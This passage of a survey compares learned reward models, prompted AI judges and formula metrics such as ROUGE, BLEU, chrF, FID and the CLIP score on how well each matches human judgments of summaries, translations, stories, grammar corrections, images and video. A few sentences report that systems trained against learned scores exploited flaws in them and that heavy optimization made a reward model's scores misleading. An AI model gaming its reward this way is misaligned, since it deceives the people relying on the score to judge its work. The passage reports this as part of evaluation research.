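Frick and colleagues then tested which of these measurements predict whether a reward model is useful for training. They trained nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with a different reward model, put the copies on Chatbot Arena and collected 12,190 votes. The best copy, trained with Athene-RM-70B, scored 1216 and the original model scored 1178, a gap that corresponds to the copy winning about 55 percent of direct comparisons between the two. The copy trained with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which had done very well on the original RewardBench, scored 1173.

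Accuracy on human preferences predicted these results best, while the two rank correlations, Spearman's and Kendall's, predicted almost nothing. Nine reward models and one base model are a small sample, but the result has a plausible explanation. During this training, each reward model only compared answers from the same Llama model. A reward model that overrates one company's style could judge those answers well and still rank the companies' systems in the wrong order.

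## For text, do reward models track human judgment better than fixed formulas?

The results so far compare learned judges with each other, not with formula metrics. In 2019, Böhm and colleagues trained a reward model on ratings of 2,500 news summaries. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used far more data and ran the first full comparison with ROUGE, a formula metric.

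### Summaries of Reddit posts and news articles

Stiennon and colleagues used Reddit posts whose writers had added a "TL;DR", a short summary. They trained models to write such summaries and collected 64,832 choices from labelers between pairs of summaries. They then trained reward models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters on these choices, using the Bradley-Terry loss.

They then measured how often each metric picked the same summary as a labeler. ROUGE scored a summary by its overlap with a human-written one. They also tried cruder rules, such as always picking the longer summary. Both summaries in a pair came from the same model, so a metric couldn't do well just by favoring the better model.

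| How the choice was made | Supervised model's summaries | Summaries from a model trained on human feedback | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another labeler | 70.8% | 60.4% | 66.9% |
| Reward model, 6.7 billion parameters | 69.7% | 62.3% | 66.5% |
| Reward model, 1.3 billion parameters | 67.5% | 57.4% | 64.8% |
| ROUGE | 56.9% | 49.9% | 55.2% |
| The longer summary | 56.9% | 55.8% | 62.4% |
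| The summary that copies more | 56.4% | 52.7% | 49.6% |

On pairs of summaries from the supervised model, ROUGE agreed with labelers' preferences exactly as often as a rule that always picked the longer summary. The larger reward model's agreement with labelers was within about one percentage point of their agreement with each other.

The gap between 57 and 70 percent agreement greatly affects how many summaries are needed to compare two systems. Suppose that these rates still hold when the two summaries come from different systems, and that each metric's errors favor neither system. If people prefer one system's summary on 60 percent of posts, the reward model rates that system's summary higher on about 54 percent of posts, and ROUGE does so on about 51.4 percent. ROUGE therefore needs about eight times as many summaries to detect the difference.

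On summaries from the model trained on human feedback, ROUGE did no better than chance. Labelers also agreed with each other less often on these summaries, probably because they were closer in quality. The reward model agreed with labelers 62.3 percent of the time, slightly more than the 60.4 percent agreement among labelers, but the labelers' figure has a standard error of nearly 6 points. These summaries were also a harder test for the reward model because the team had used it to train the system that wrote them. Its scores still distinguished better summaries from worse ones, although in another experiment much stronger optimization made an earlier reward model's scores misleading.

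ROUGE also ranked the systems in the wrong order, scoring the models trained on human feedback slightly lower than the supervised ones. But labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter feedback model's summaries to the posters' own 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a supervised model ten times its size.

Part of the problem is that a metric based on similarity to a reference can't reward a summary for being better than the reference, and the references were often poor. The news articles came from CNN/DailyMail, a standard dataset that uses the news sites' "highlights" as reference summaries. On a 7-point scale, labelers rated the highlights 5.54 on average and the article's first three sentences 6.23. The researchers examined 20 cases in which labelers had strongly preferred the opening sentences. In 13 of them the highlights left out a key point, and in 10 they contained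 information that wasn't in the article.

The reward models were not trained on news summaries, yet the larger one matched labelers on 66.5 percent of the news pairs, almost as often as labelers matched each other. This is good evidence that it had learned something about summaries in general, although the length rule reached 62.4 percent, which makes the result less impressive. (The paper's main text gives 62.4 percent as the smaller reward model's result, but the appendix gives it as the length rule's.) Agreement can also be higher than it is between two individual labelers. The majority choice of several labelers matched a further labeler 74.5 percent of the time, though with a standard error of almost 7 points.

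### What the reward model noticed

Stiennon and colleagues also tested the reward models on pairs consisting of a summary and a version that labelers had improved with small edits. Other labelers, who didn't know which version was edited, preferred the edited one 84.1 percent of the time. The larger reward model scored it higher 82.8 percent of the time.

In another test, the team swapped the people's roles in a summary. "My brother left his girlfriend because she lied" and "My brother's girlfriend left because he lied" share most of their words, so a metric based on word overlap can barely distinguish them. The larger reward model scored the original higher in 97.2 percent of such pairs. It also scored the opening three sentences of a post higher than the same sentences in shuffled order 75.5 percent of the time, while ROUGE is largely insensitive to sentence order.

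The reward model did worst on edits that made a summary shorter. It scored the shortened version higher only 62.6 percent of the time, while people preferred that version 76.4 percent of the time. When the edit made the summary longer, the model scored the improved version higher as often as people preferred it. It scored a post's title above the same title written twice only 58.4 percent of the time. Another summary described a friend who smashed the poster's phone after seeing a picture of a tarantula. When a labeler corrected the ending to say that the poster had lost a phone, not a good friend, the summary's score fell by 0.64.

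Gehrmann objects that Stiennon and colleagues compared their reward models only with ROUGE and simple rules. They left out existing metrics that compare meaning instead of words and didn't use other researchers' human preference data. Their results therefore show that a reward model beats word overlap on summaries, but not that it beats the best metric available at the time.

### Translation metrics trained on ratings

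Translation researchers have compared metrics with human judgments for much longer. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly contest in which developers submit metrics and the organizers compare the metrics' scores with human ratings. Metrics trained on human ratings, such as COMET and Google's MetricX, overtook BLEU there. The organizers subtitled their 2022 results "Stop using BLEU – neural metrics are better and more robust".

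These metrics are trained on ratings of single translations rather than choices between two, so strictly speaking they aren't reward models. A typical one minimizes the squared difference between its score and the human rating. Unlike Bradley-Terry training, this gives the scores a fixed scale, which makes it safer to average them over different texts.

A drawback of rating scales is that people use them very differently. In *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on the Chinese company Tencent's translation models, ten professional annotators each scored the same 651 translations from 0 to 100. The ten scores for a translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points. Asking annotators to choose between two translations removes part of this variation, because a strict annotator is strict with both.

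COMET also usually takes a human reference translation as input along with the source text, whereas most reward models take only the prompt and the output. A good reference can help a lot. In the 2025 results, reported in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie and colleagues, 2025), large language models did well at ranking systems, but older metrics that use references did better on individual passages.

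A year later the language models were ahead on both. WMT26 (2026) covered 21 language pairs, and its organizers asked entrants to prioritize eight, including Czech–German and English–Northern Sámi. *Hy-MT3* reproduces some of the organizers' results for those eight. The segment-level figure is the correlation between metric and human scores for the differences between translations. The system-level figure measures whether metric and human scores favor the same system in each pair, with similar confidence. A perfect score on either is 1.

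| Evaluator | Kind | Uses a reference | Segment level | System level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Prompted judge | No | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Prompted judge | No | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET22 | Rating-trained | Yes | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | Formula | Yes | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| spBLEU | Formula | Yes | 0.566 | 0.885 |
| xCOMET XXL | Rating-trained | Yes | 0.540 | 0.822 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Prompted judge | No | 0.510 | 0.884 |
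| COMETKiwi22 | Rating-trained | No | 0.426 | 0.724 |

chrF counts shared sequences of characters, and spBLEU is BLEU computed on pieces of words. Both ranked systems better than any of the three rating-trained metrics in the table, four years after the organizers told everyone to stop using BLEU.

This result has several possible explanations. COMET22 learned from ratings of older systems, and since 2025 the contest has used passages of several sentences instead of shorter segments. Northern Sámi and some of the other languages probably had little or no training data. The 2026 references may also have helped the formulas. The organizers made these references by correcting machine translations or by generating and selecting text automatically, so their wording may be closer to the competing systems' output than a fresh human translation's would be.

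The table shows that a trained metric can go out of date. A team that chose COMET22 in 2022 and still used it would now rank systems less accurately for these languages than with chrF. The table doesn't settle what a newer trained metric could do. It has no entry for MetricX, and the organizers subtitled their findings "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", according to Machine Translate's *WMT26* programme.

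At the system level, chrF is also not far behind the best prompted judge (0.890 against 0.924). Its segment-level correlation is much lower, but errors on single passages partly cancel out over a whole test set. Someone who has reference translations and only wants a rough ranking of systems may get it from chrF at almost no cost.

### Specialized metrics against general language models

Gehrmann ran two small experiments to see what the reward model and metrics communities lose by ignoring each other's work. The first used RewardBench-M, a multilingual benchmark for reward models. In one part, models must pick which of two translations people rated higher. The benchmark's developers found that models struggled when the ratings were close and concluded that such cases need "more sophisticated mechanisms", but they hadn't tried any translation metrics. Gehrmann tested CometKiwi, a 2022 metric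 with 550 million parameters that needs no reference translation, against the two models that had done best on these hard pairs.

| Direction | CometKiwi | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 68% | 61% | 69% |
| English to Chinese | 86% | 80% | 79% |
| German to English | 59% | 71% | 62% |
| Chinese to English | 59% | 77% | 76% |

CometKiwi did best overall on translations out of English, averaging 77 percent against 74 for Aya Expanse and 70.5 for GPT-4o. It came last in both directions into English, by up to 18 points. Gehrmann's claim is therefore limited to non-English output, where the result is striking for such a small and old model. The result may not hold for current language models, since GPT-4o and Aya Expanse both date from 2024, and the 2022 version of CometKiwi comes last in the WMT26 table.

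In the second experiment, language models judged whether articles supported their summaries. The data came from SEAHORSE, a metrics benchmark with more than 100,000 human judgments in several languages. Gehrmann gave the models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with large reasoning budgets, the same instructions as the human annotators. The best model reached a correlation of 0.50 with the human answers, compared with 0.59 for a metric that SEAHORSE's developers had fine-tuned on the same kind of judgments.

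The set-up may explain part of the gap. The language models had to answer yes or no, whereas a trained metric can give a doubtful summary a middling score, which tends to raise a correlation. Gehrmann also used only 7,793 of the 18,330 test examples and reports accuracy for the language models but not for the fine-tuned metric, so the metric's 0.59 may come from the original SEAHORSE paper and the full test set. The metric had also learned from this dataset's own annotators, so it had picked up any habits they had.

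Gehrmann cites another study in which prompted judges beat fine-tuned metrics on similar tasks, and concludes only that it "remains unclear" whether the judges have caught up. Both experiments compared specialized metrics with prompted judges, not with scalar reward models like InstructGPT's, so the evidence about reward models is indirect.

Gehrmann argues more broadly that metrics researchers and reward model developers keep making the same mistakes. In the 2010s, researchers who used word overlap as a reward got systems that produced the right words in clumsy sentences. They responded with metrics that compare meaning, which reduced the problem. Reward model developers later had a similar problem when systems learned to exploit flaws in the learned score. Metrics researchers had also spent years studying how to handle ties, how to check whether scores are calibrated, and why a metric can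 perform differently on single outputs and on whole systems. Benchmarks for reward models often omit these checks.

Gehrmann therefore wants developers to test new methods on both kinds of benchmark. A method called MetaMetrics, which tunes a combination of metrics to fit human preferences, has already scored highly both in the WMT contest and on RewardBench, though with a different model each time. Metrics researchers could also copy the habit of moving on to better models instead of keeping an outdated default for years. The WMT26 results for COMET22 support that advice.

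But Gehrmann doesn't want the fields to merge. One reason is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If developers train a system to raise a score, they need a different score to check the result. Reward models also have to reflect their owner's policies, such as which requests to refuse, so two companies' reward models may disagree for good reasons. A metric should instead have a standard definition that people in different organizations can understand and use.

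### Stories and grammar

A reference text is of little use for some tasks because good outputs can have almost nothing in common. Two good stories written from the same prompt, for example, may share no characters, plot or sentences. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares trained reward models with prompted judges on fiction and leaves out formula metrics.

Fein and colleagues took their data from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to prompts and readers vote for them. A story may have more votes just because it has been online longer, so they paired stories only if the newer one had clearly more votes. They also balanced the lengths, because the more popular story was longer in 65 percent of the pairs. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing.

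The best prompted judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the readers on 73 percent of the test pairs. The best scalar reward model, with 8 billion parameters, reached 78 percent, as did a generative reward model that output only its choice. When Fein and colleagues trained a generative model to write out its reasons first, accuracy fell to 72 percent. How the training pairs were filtered mattered more than how many there were. Small reward models trained on a much larger set of 395,000 pairs, matched without regard to posting time, levelled off at 65 percent. Those trained on about a million pairs that accounted for posting time but weren't balanced for length levelled off at 70 percent.

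The prompted judges all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may have closed the five-point gap. Part of the gap also reflects knowledge of one forum's taste. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that votes depend on humor, timing and an author's reputation as well as on the writing.

Fein and colleagues' reward model did much worse outside the forum. They generated 64 stories for each of 40 prompts with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, had the reward model pick the best and worst, and showed each pair to between 10 and 13 people. Readers preferred the story it had picked as best 56.4 percent of the time. With at least 400 votes, that preference is probably not due to chance, but it is small for a comparison between the best and worst of 64 stories. They also tested the model on five other sets of writing comparisons, most of them involving text by language models. It scored 67 percent on one set and between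 47 and 54 percent on the other four, where guessing would get 50 percent.

Grammar correction falls between translation and fiction in how many outputs are acceptable, since there are usually several ways to fix a sentence, but not very many. The standard metrics, M² and ERRANT, compare a system's edits with those in a reference correction. If the reference changes "She go home" to "She goes home", a system that writes "She went home" loses credit, even though its sentence is correct. Wu, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reference-Based Evaluation*, trained small reward models on SEEDA, a collection of human judgments of corrected sentences, and compared them with these metrics and with prompted judges.

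| Evaluator | Accuracy on pairs | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 1.5 billion parameters | 84% | 0.62 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 83% | 0.63 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 80% | 0.60 |
| GLEU, a word-overlap metric | 61% | 0.23 |
| M² | 50% | 0.17 |
| ERRANT | 47% | 0.13 |

ERRANT's rank correlation is positive, so it isn't really worse than guessing. It probably gave many pairs equal scores, which would count as misses. The reward model still leads all three reference-based metrics by more than 20 points and is level with GPT-5, despite being far smaller.

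This result may somewhat overstate how well the reward model tracks human judgment. Wu and colleagues trained on four fifths of the SEEDA pairs and tested on the rest, in rotation. They describe splitting the data by pair, not by source sentence, so the same correction could appear in both training and test data. A model that has learned that people preferred correction A to B and B to C can easily predict their preference between A and C. Ouyang and colleagues had trouble with the same kind of overlap when they pooled their pairs. The test also covers only one dataset, and Wu and colleagues warn that other groups of learners or styles of correction may require new human judgments.

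For summaries and grammar, metrics trained on human judgments of the same task clearly beat word overlap. In translation, that advantage can disappear when the languages, systems or text lengths change. A general-purpose judge is less narrow, but GPT-4o's results on German and Chinese output show that it doesn't always beat a specialized metric.

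## For images, video and sound, do reward models track human judgment better than fixed formulas?

Text metrics such as ROUGE compare an output with something a person wrote for the same task. Developers of image generators rarely have such a reference, because many different pictures would suit a prompt such as "a panda bear as a mad scientist". For years they relied on two other formula metrics, FID and the CLIP score.

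### What FID and the CLIP score leave out

FID compares collections of images, so it can't score a single image, and it doesn't use the prompts. If a system's outputs were shuffled so that every prompt was paired with an image made for a different prompt, the FID would stay the same.

The real images usually come from MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs with captions such as "A man is doing a trick on a skateboard". A good FID therefore means a system's pictures resemble ordinary snapshots. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, object that people arguably use image generators mainly to create fiction, which can't be photographed. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, add that some generators may have been trained on MS-COCO, which would give them an unfair advantage.

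The CLIP score does use the prompt, but it measures only how well the picture matches the text, so a portrait of a violinist with seven fingers on one hand can still score well. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) asked more than 40 AI researchers to compare pairs of generated images, both overall and on six separate aspects. Overall preference was closely tied to aesthetics, style, anatomy, visual artifacts and composition, but not to whether the requested objects were present, which is the most basic part of matching a prompt. Composition also concerns the prompt, since it covers where things are, but *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) points out that the CLIP score often misses errors of that kind.

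### ImageReward and six generators

Xu and colleagues had annotators rank four to nine images for each of 8,878 prompts written by real users, which gave about 137,000 comparisons. They used these to train ImageReward with the same Bradley-Terry loss as InstructGPT, starting from BLIP, a network that processes images and text together. Like Ouyang and colleagues, they found that the network quickly overfitted, and they limited this by freezing some of its layers.

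On 6,399 comparisons from prompts that weren't in the training data, ImageReward picked the image people preferred 65.1 percent of the time, against 54.8 percent for the CLIP score. Two annotators agreed about 65.3 percent of the time, so ImageReward predicted an annotator's choice about as well as another annotator would have.

The team then compared how people and the metrics ranked six generators. The table shows these rankings, and its last row gives each metric's Spearman correlation with the human ranking.

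| Generator | People | ImageReward, user prompts | CLIP score, user prompts | ImageReward, MS-COCO | FID, MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openjourney | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| DALL-E 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Versatile Diffusion | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| CogView 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **Correlation with people** | | **1.00** | **0.60** | **0.77** | **0.09** |

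ImageReward's perfect correlation with the human ranking is based on only six systems. A random order would have a 1 in 720 chance of matching the human one, so ImageReward's result is unlikely to be luck. The size of its lead over the CLIP score is much less certain, because most of the CLIP score's shortfall comes from one generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, which it ranked first. If it had ranked that generator fourth and kept the others in the same order, its correlation would have been 0.94.

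The researchers ranked the images themselves, following the guidelines they had written for the annotators. ImageReward was trained on judgments made under those guidelines, so it was more likely to agree with the researchers than with outsiders. The human ranking also used only the best of ten images from each generator for each of 100 prompts, while the ImageReward and CLIP scores were averaged over all ten.

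The two MS-COCO columns are weaker evidence, because nobody judged the MS-COCO images. Xu and colleagues instead compared the scores for those images with the human ranking from the user prompts. Part of the disagreement may therefore reflect the difference in prompts, since a generator that is good at fantasy art may not be good at kitchens. ImageReward's own correlation fell from 1.00 to 0.77 when the prompts changed. But the difference in prompts can't explain why FID did so much worse than ImageReward on the same dataset.

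### PickScore and the negative correlation for FID

Kirstain and colleagues collected preferences through a web app. A user typed a prompt, saw two images and either picked one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one, and the user chose again. The training set had 583,747 choices from 4,375 people. Unlike paid annotators, these users judged images they wanted for themselves.

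The team created PickScore by using the choices to fine-tune CLIP-H, a version of CLIP. The loss was close to InstructGPT's, except that it kept ties and trained the network to give each tied image a 50 percent chance of being preferred. PickScore and CLIP-H have the same architecture and compute scores in the same way, so comparing them shows what the preference data added. On 500 test examples, PickScore scored 70.5 percent and CLIP-H 60.8 percent. Guessing would have scored 56.8 percent, because the team gave half a point when either the user or the scorer, but not both, chose a tie.

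Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's performance "superhuman" because people scored 68.0 percent on the same task, 2.5 points lower. But those people were the researchers' friends and colleagues, and they had to guess what a stranger had in mind. With 500 examples, the gap could also be due to chance.

In a comparison of PickScore and FID, people ranked images generated for 100 MS-COCO captions. PickScore's correlation with the human rankings was 0.917, while FID's was −0.900, so settings with better FID scores generally produced images people liked less.

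The test's design explains much of this result. The nine "systems" were three models, each run at three values of the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the image. Higher values tend to produce more vivid pictures. Kirstain and colleagues suggest that people prefer these pictures, but that they score worse on FID because they look less like the photographs in MS-COCO. The −0.900 result is good evidence against using FID to choose a guidance scale, but much weaker evidence about how FID ranks different models, because the test included only three.

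The team's larger test covered 45 systems, which were four models at various guidance scales, and used 14,000 choices by users of the app. It left out FID, which needs a set of real images for comparison. PickScore's ratings correlated at 0.790 with ratings based on the users' choices. HPS, another reward model from 2023, reached 0.670, ImageReward 0.492 and CLIP-H 0.313. ImageReward still did better than CLIP-H, but far worse than in its own developers' test.

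FID rankings also differ from human rankings for later generators. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) compared five models from 2023 and 2024 on portraits of people in different occupations. FID, with real face photographs as the reference, ranked DALL-E 3 first and FLUX.1-dev third, but voters ranked FLUX.1-dev first for image quality and DALL-E 3 last. The CLIP score did no better on English prompts. It ranked Playground v2.5 first for the match between prompt and picture, while voters ranked that model fourth for prompt alignment.

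This study was small, with 459 comparisons across ten pairs of models, and all the images were portraits. But DALL-E 3 also came only fourth of these five models on a public arena run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. It may have a good FID partly because it produced the most even mix of ethnicities. FID compares whole collections, so variety can improve it, whereas voters judging image quality saw at most four pictures per model at a time. Variety is valuable in a generator, but a reward model that scores one image at a time can't measure it.

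### HPSv3: more data and more annotators

Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, tried to fix the earlier scorers' reliance on old training images and unreliable labels. Their dataset has 1.17 million comparisons and includes outputs from newer generators, real photographs and choices by users of Midjourney, a commercial image generator. Apart from the Midjourney choices, between 9 and 19 people judged each pair, and the team trained only on pairs with very high agreement. To qualify, annotators had to match professional artists' choices on at least 16 of 20 test pairs.

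The team also changed the loss. An ordinary reward model gives each image one score. HPSv3 instead predicts a bell curve of possible scores, with a mean μ and a spread s, and averages the Bradley-Terry probability over both curves:

$$P(A \succ B) = \iint \sigma(r_A - r_B)\; N(r_A;\,\mu_A, s_A)\; N(r_B;\,\mu_B, s_B)\; dr_A\, dr_B$$

If A's mean score is 2 points higher than B's and neither score has any spread, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 0.88. If each score has a standard deviation of 2, the chance falls to about 0.73. If the pair is labeled as a preference for B, the loss is about 1.3 with this spread, instead of 2.1 without it. The network can treat a difficult pair as uncertain, so a mistaken label distorts its scores less.

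The new loss raised accuracy modestly, from 76.3 to 76.9 percent on the team's own test set and from 70.6 to 72.8 percent on Kirstain and colleagues' test set. The choice of network had a much larger effect. When the team trained CLIP instead of a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, accuracy on their own test set was only 63.5 percent.

Ma and colleagues also compared rankings of 11 generators. HPSv3's ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with the human ranking, compared with 0.81 for PickScore, 0.77 for ImageReward and 0.30 for CLIP. However, HPSv3's training data included human judgments of images from seven of the 11 generators. An older model that predicts how attractive a picture is, without using the prompt, reached 0.76, which suggests that attractiveness alone predicted much of the human ranking in this test.

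The table puts the system-level results side by side.

| Test | Systems | HPSv3 | PickScore | ImageReward | CLIP | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, user prompts | 6 | – | – | 1.00 | 0.60 | – |
| Xu and colleagues, MS-COCO | 6 | – | – | 0.77 | – | 0.09 |
| Kirstain and colleagues, MS-COCO | 9 | – | 0.917 | – | – | −0.900 |
| Kirstain and colleagues, app users | 45 | – | 0.790 | 0.492 | 0.313 | – |
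| Ma and colleagues | 11 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.30 | – |

In every row, the scorer that came first belonged to the team that ran the test, so these results are a poor guide to which trained scorer is best. They are much better evidence that trained scorers beat CLIP and FID, because all three teams found this, and ImageReward and PickScore also beat CLIP in rival teams' tests.

### How the scorers did on newer images

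*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (May 2026) compared several trained reward models with general vision-language models that had only been given instructions. The images came from the text-to-image part of Multimodal RewardBench 2, which Hu and colleagues built at Meta. HPSv3 picked the image people preferred 60.2 percent of the time, PickScore 58.6 percent and ImageReward 54.0 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was only prompted, reached 75.1 percent.

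The benchmark's paper confirms the figures for the trained scorers. It gives 74.4 percent for Gemini 3 Pro but doesn't include Gemini 3.1 Pro. Another paper, *RubricRM* (2026), also lists 74.4 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Whichever version the score belongs to, the prompted judge is about 14 points ahead of the best of the three trained scorers.

The benchmark has 1,000 text-to-image pairs from generators such as GPT-image-1, Imagen 4 and FLUX. To find difficult pairs, Hu and colleagues first showed each candidate pair to nine prompted judges, in both orders, and discarded it if at least 90 percent of the 18 verdicts agreed. Three professional annotators then judged each remaining pair, and the team dropped those on which the annotators disagreed strongly or saw little difference. Annotators agreed 95.3 percent of the time on the remaining text-to-image pairs, so disagreement among people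 can't explain the low scores, though it could for ImageReward's original test. The first filter removed pairs on which the prompted judges mostly agreed, so if anything it should have made those judges look worse.

The next table adds results from two other test sets. One is Ma and colleagues' own, which matches HPSv3's training data. The other is GenAI-Bench, which dates from 2024. Its figures come from *Think Before You Score* (Bai, Tang and colleagues, 2026).

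| Judge | Kind | HPSv3's test set | GenAI-Bench | Multimodal RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Formula | 48.6% | – | 51.0% |
| ImageReward | Reward model | 58.6% | – | 54.0% |
| PickScore | Reward model | 65.6% | – | 58.6% |
| HPSv3 | Reward model | 76.9% | 70.8% | 60.2% |
| GPT-5 | Prompted judge | 72.4% | – | 70.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompted judge | – | 66.2% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Prompted judge | – | 73.1% | 74.4% |
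| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Prompted judge | 76.6% | – | 75.1% |

HPSv3 beats GPT-5 by 4.5 points on its own test set but trails it by more than 10 on the newer Multimodal RewardBench 2. It also trails Gemini 2.5 Pro on that benchmark, though it leads on GenAI-Bench. That lead is somewhat doubtful because *RubricRM* found mismatched images and wrong labels in GenAI-Bench. HPSv3's advantage over PickScore shrinks from 11 points on its own test set to less than 2 on Multimodal RewardBench 2, a difference that could be chance with 1,000 pairs. Even on HPSv3's test set, Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly ties with it, although as far as anyone has reported, Gemini was not trained on HPSv3's preference data.

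### Is it age?

The explanation may be that the trained scorers have gone out of date, as COMET22 seems to have done in translation. They learned from the faults of older generators, such as mangled hands and blurry faces, and newer generators make different mistakes. Hu and colleagues suggest this, but only as a "plausible explanation", and their benchmark also differs from the older test sets in other ways.

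Many of its prompts demand reasoning or legible text within the picture, and a large general model may interpret these prompts better. Also, 57.4 percent of its pairs contain two images from the same generator, which are harder for all scorers to judge. Gemini 3 Pro was right on 70.4 percent of these pairs, compared with 79.7 percent of pairs from different generators. Same-generator pairs may be especially hard for HPSv3 because most of the pairs Ma and colleagues had annotated came from different generators, where recognizing the stronger system's style helps a scorer choose correctly.

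*HPSv3++* (2026), an attempt to update HPSv3, provides more direct evidence of aging. It used HPSv3 to score groups of images that one generator had made for the same prompt. The scores in a group had an average standard deviation of 3.53 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a type of generator covered by HPSv3's training, and 2.79 for Qwen-Image, a newer generator absent from its training data. HPSv3 thus separated the newer generator's images less sharply. After further training on preferences between Qwen-Image pictures, the figure for Qwen-Image doubled to 5.63, while the figure for Stable Diffusion 1.5 barely changed.

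A scorer could spread its scores more widely at random without judging any better, but HPSv3++ was also more accurate than HPSv3. It scored 76.3 percent on GenAI-Bench, against HPSv3's 70.8, and 86.7 percent on HPSv3's own test set, against 76.9. These gains can't all come from updating the scorer for newer images, because the test sets contain older ones. The team had also moved to a newer network, with 8 billion parameters, and changed the training method. Developers can therefore improve a trained scorer a good deal, but these results don't show how much of the improvement came from fresh data.

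Prompted judges also become outdated. GPT-4o, the judge in many image benchmarks, scored 60.3 percent on Multimodal RewardBench 2, level with HPSv3, and Hu and colleagues consider it no longer suitable for evaluating the best generators. Prompted judges from that period also had no clear advantage over trained scorers in Parthasarathy and colleagues' study, one of the few comparisons by researchers with no scorer of their own to promote. On images from 14 openly available generators, PickScore's correlation with people's overall ratings was 0.498, compared with 0.461 for GPT-4o, 0.407 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.398 for ImageReward. By Cohen's κ, another measure of agreement, GPT-4o was slightly ahead of PickScore.

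Most of the change since then has been in the general models. Someone who uses a prompted judge can switch to a better model and keep the same instructions, while the owner of a trained scorer has to collect new preferences and train again. But when a benchmark switches judges, its new scores aren't comparable with its old ones.

For a given network, training on preferences still helps. In Hu and colleagues' results, the CLIP score was right on 51.0 percent of pairs, while PickScore, a CLIP network trained on preferences, was right on 58.6 percent. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right on 50.4 percent when only prompted, while UnifiedReward, a reward model built on it, was right on 59.8 percent. Both gains are smaller than the gap between either trained scorer and a leading general model.

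Newer trained judges have narrowed that gap. In October 2026, Bai and colleagues reported 67.9 percent for a 9-billion-parameter model that writes its own criteria before scoring an image. That figure excludes pairs the model scored equally, so it may be slightly high. It is well above HPSv3's 60.2 percent but below Gemini 3 Pro's 74.4.

All these percentages measure item-level agreement, which is a poor guide to how well HPSv3 would rank today's generators. More than half of the pairs in Multimodal RewardBench 2 don't compare two generators. Hu and colleagues tested one practical use by having seven prompted judges pick the best of eight outputs. Judges with higher accuracy on the benchmark picked better outputs, with correlations above 0.8. When GPT-5 chose, FLUX's score on GenAI-Bench rose from 73 to 79 percent. The experiment didn't include any trained scorers, and it provides little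 evidence about how well judges rank different systems, since all eight outputs came from the same one.

### Editing images

Judging an image edit requires checking that the requested change was made and that everything else stayed the same. FID and CLIP score are poorly suited to this because neither compares the edited picture with the original.

The trained scorer EditReward does better on image editing than its text-to-image counterparts, at least in Hu and colleagues' benchmark. It was right 67.2 percent of the time on edits of a single image, compared with 66.4 percent for Qwen3-VL-32B, a prompted open model, and 74.3 percent for GPT-5.

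On *GEditBench v2* (2026), EditReward had almost the same accuracy, 67.4 percent, but the prompted judges did better. Gemini 3 Pro scored 87.1 percent, GPT-5.1 76.9, and even the small Qwen3-VL-8B 73.1. EditReward's accuracy also varied by task. It was right on 92 percent of chart edits, close to Gemini 3 Pro's 95, but on only 49 percent of color tone edits, compared with Gemini 3 Pro's 87. A benchmark that used EditReward would be reliable for some kinds of edit and close to chance for others, and its average score would hide the difference.

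### Video and sound

According to *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), most reward models focus on text and images and offer limited support for video and audio. The evidence from images applies only partly to video, because video has faults that no single frame reveals, such as jerky movement or a face that slowly turns into someone else's.

VBench, a widely used video benchmark, scores videos on fixed dimensions, such as subject consistency, motion smoothness and amount of movement. It computes each one separately, so developers can see where their system is weak. But the dimensions can conflict. A clip in which nothing moves is perfectly smooth and consistent, but almost everyone would find it boring. Anyone who wants a single ranking has to decide how much each dimension should count.

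Preference-trained scorers learn those weights from human judgments instead. VisionReward asks a vision-language model a list of yes-or-no questions about a clip and fits the weight of each answer to human choices. VideoReward scores visual quality, motion quality and the match with the prompt separately. *Omni-Reward* lists VideoGen-RewardBench, which covers the same three qualities, as a suitable test for video scorers. Accuracy on its pairs can show whether learned weights predict people's choices, but testing whether they rank whole systems better than VBench does would require human rankings of many generators, including some newer than the scorers' training data.

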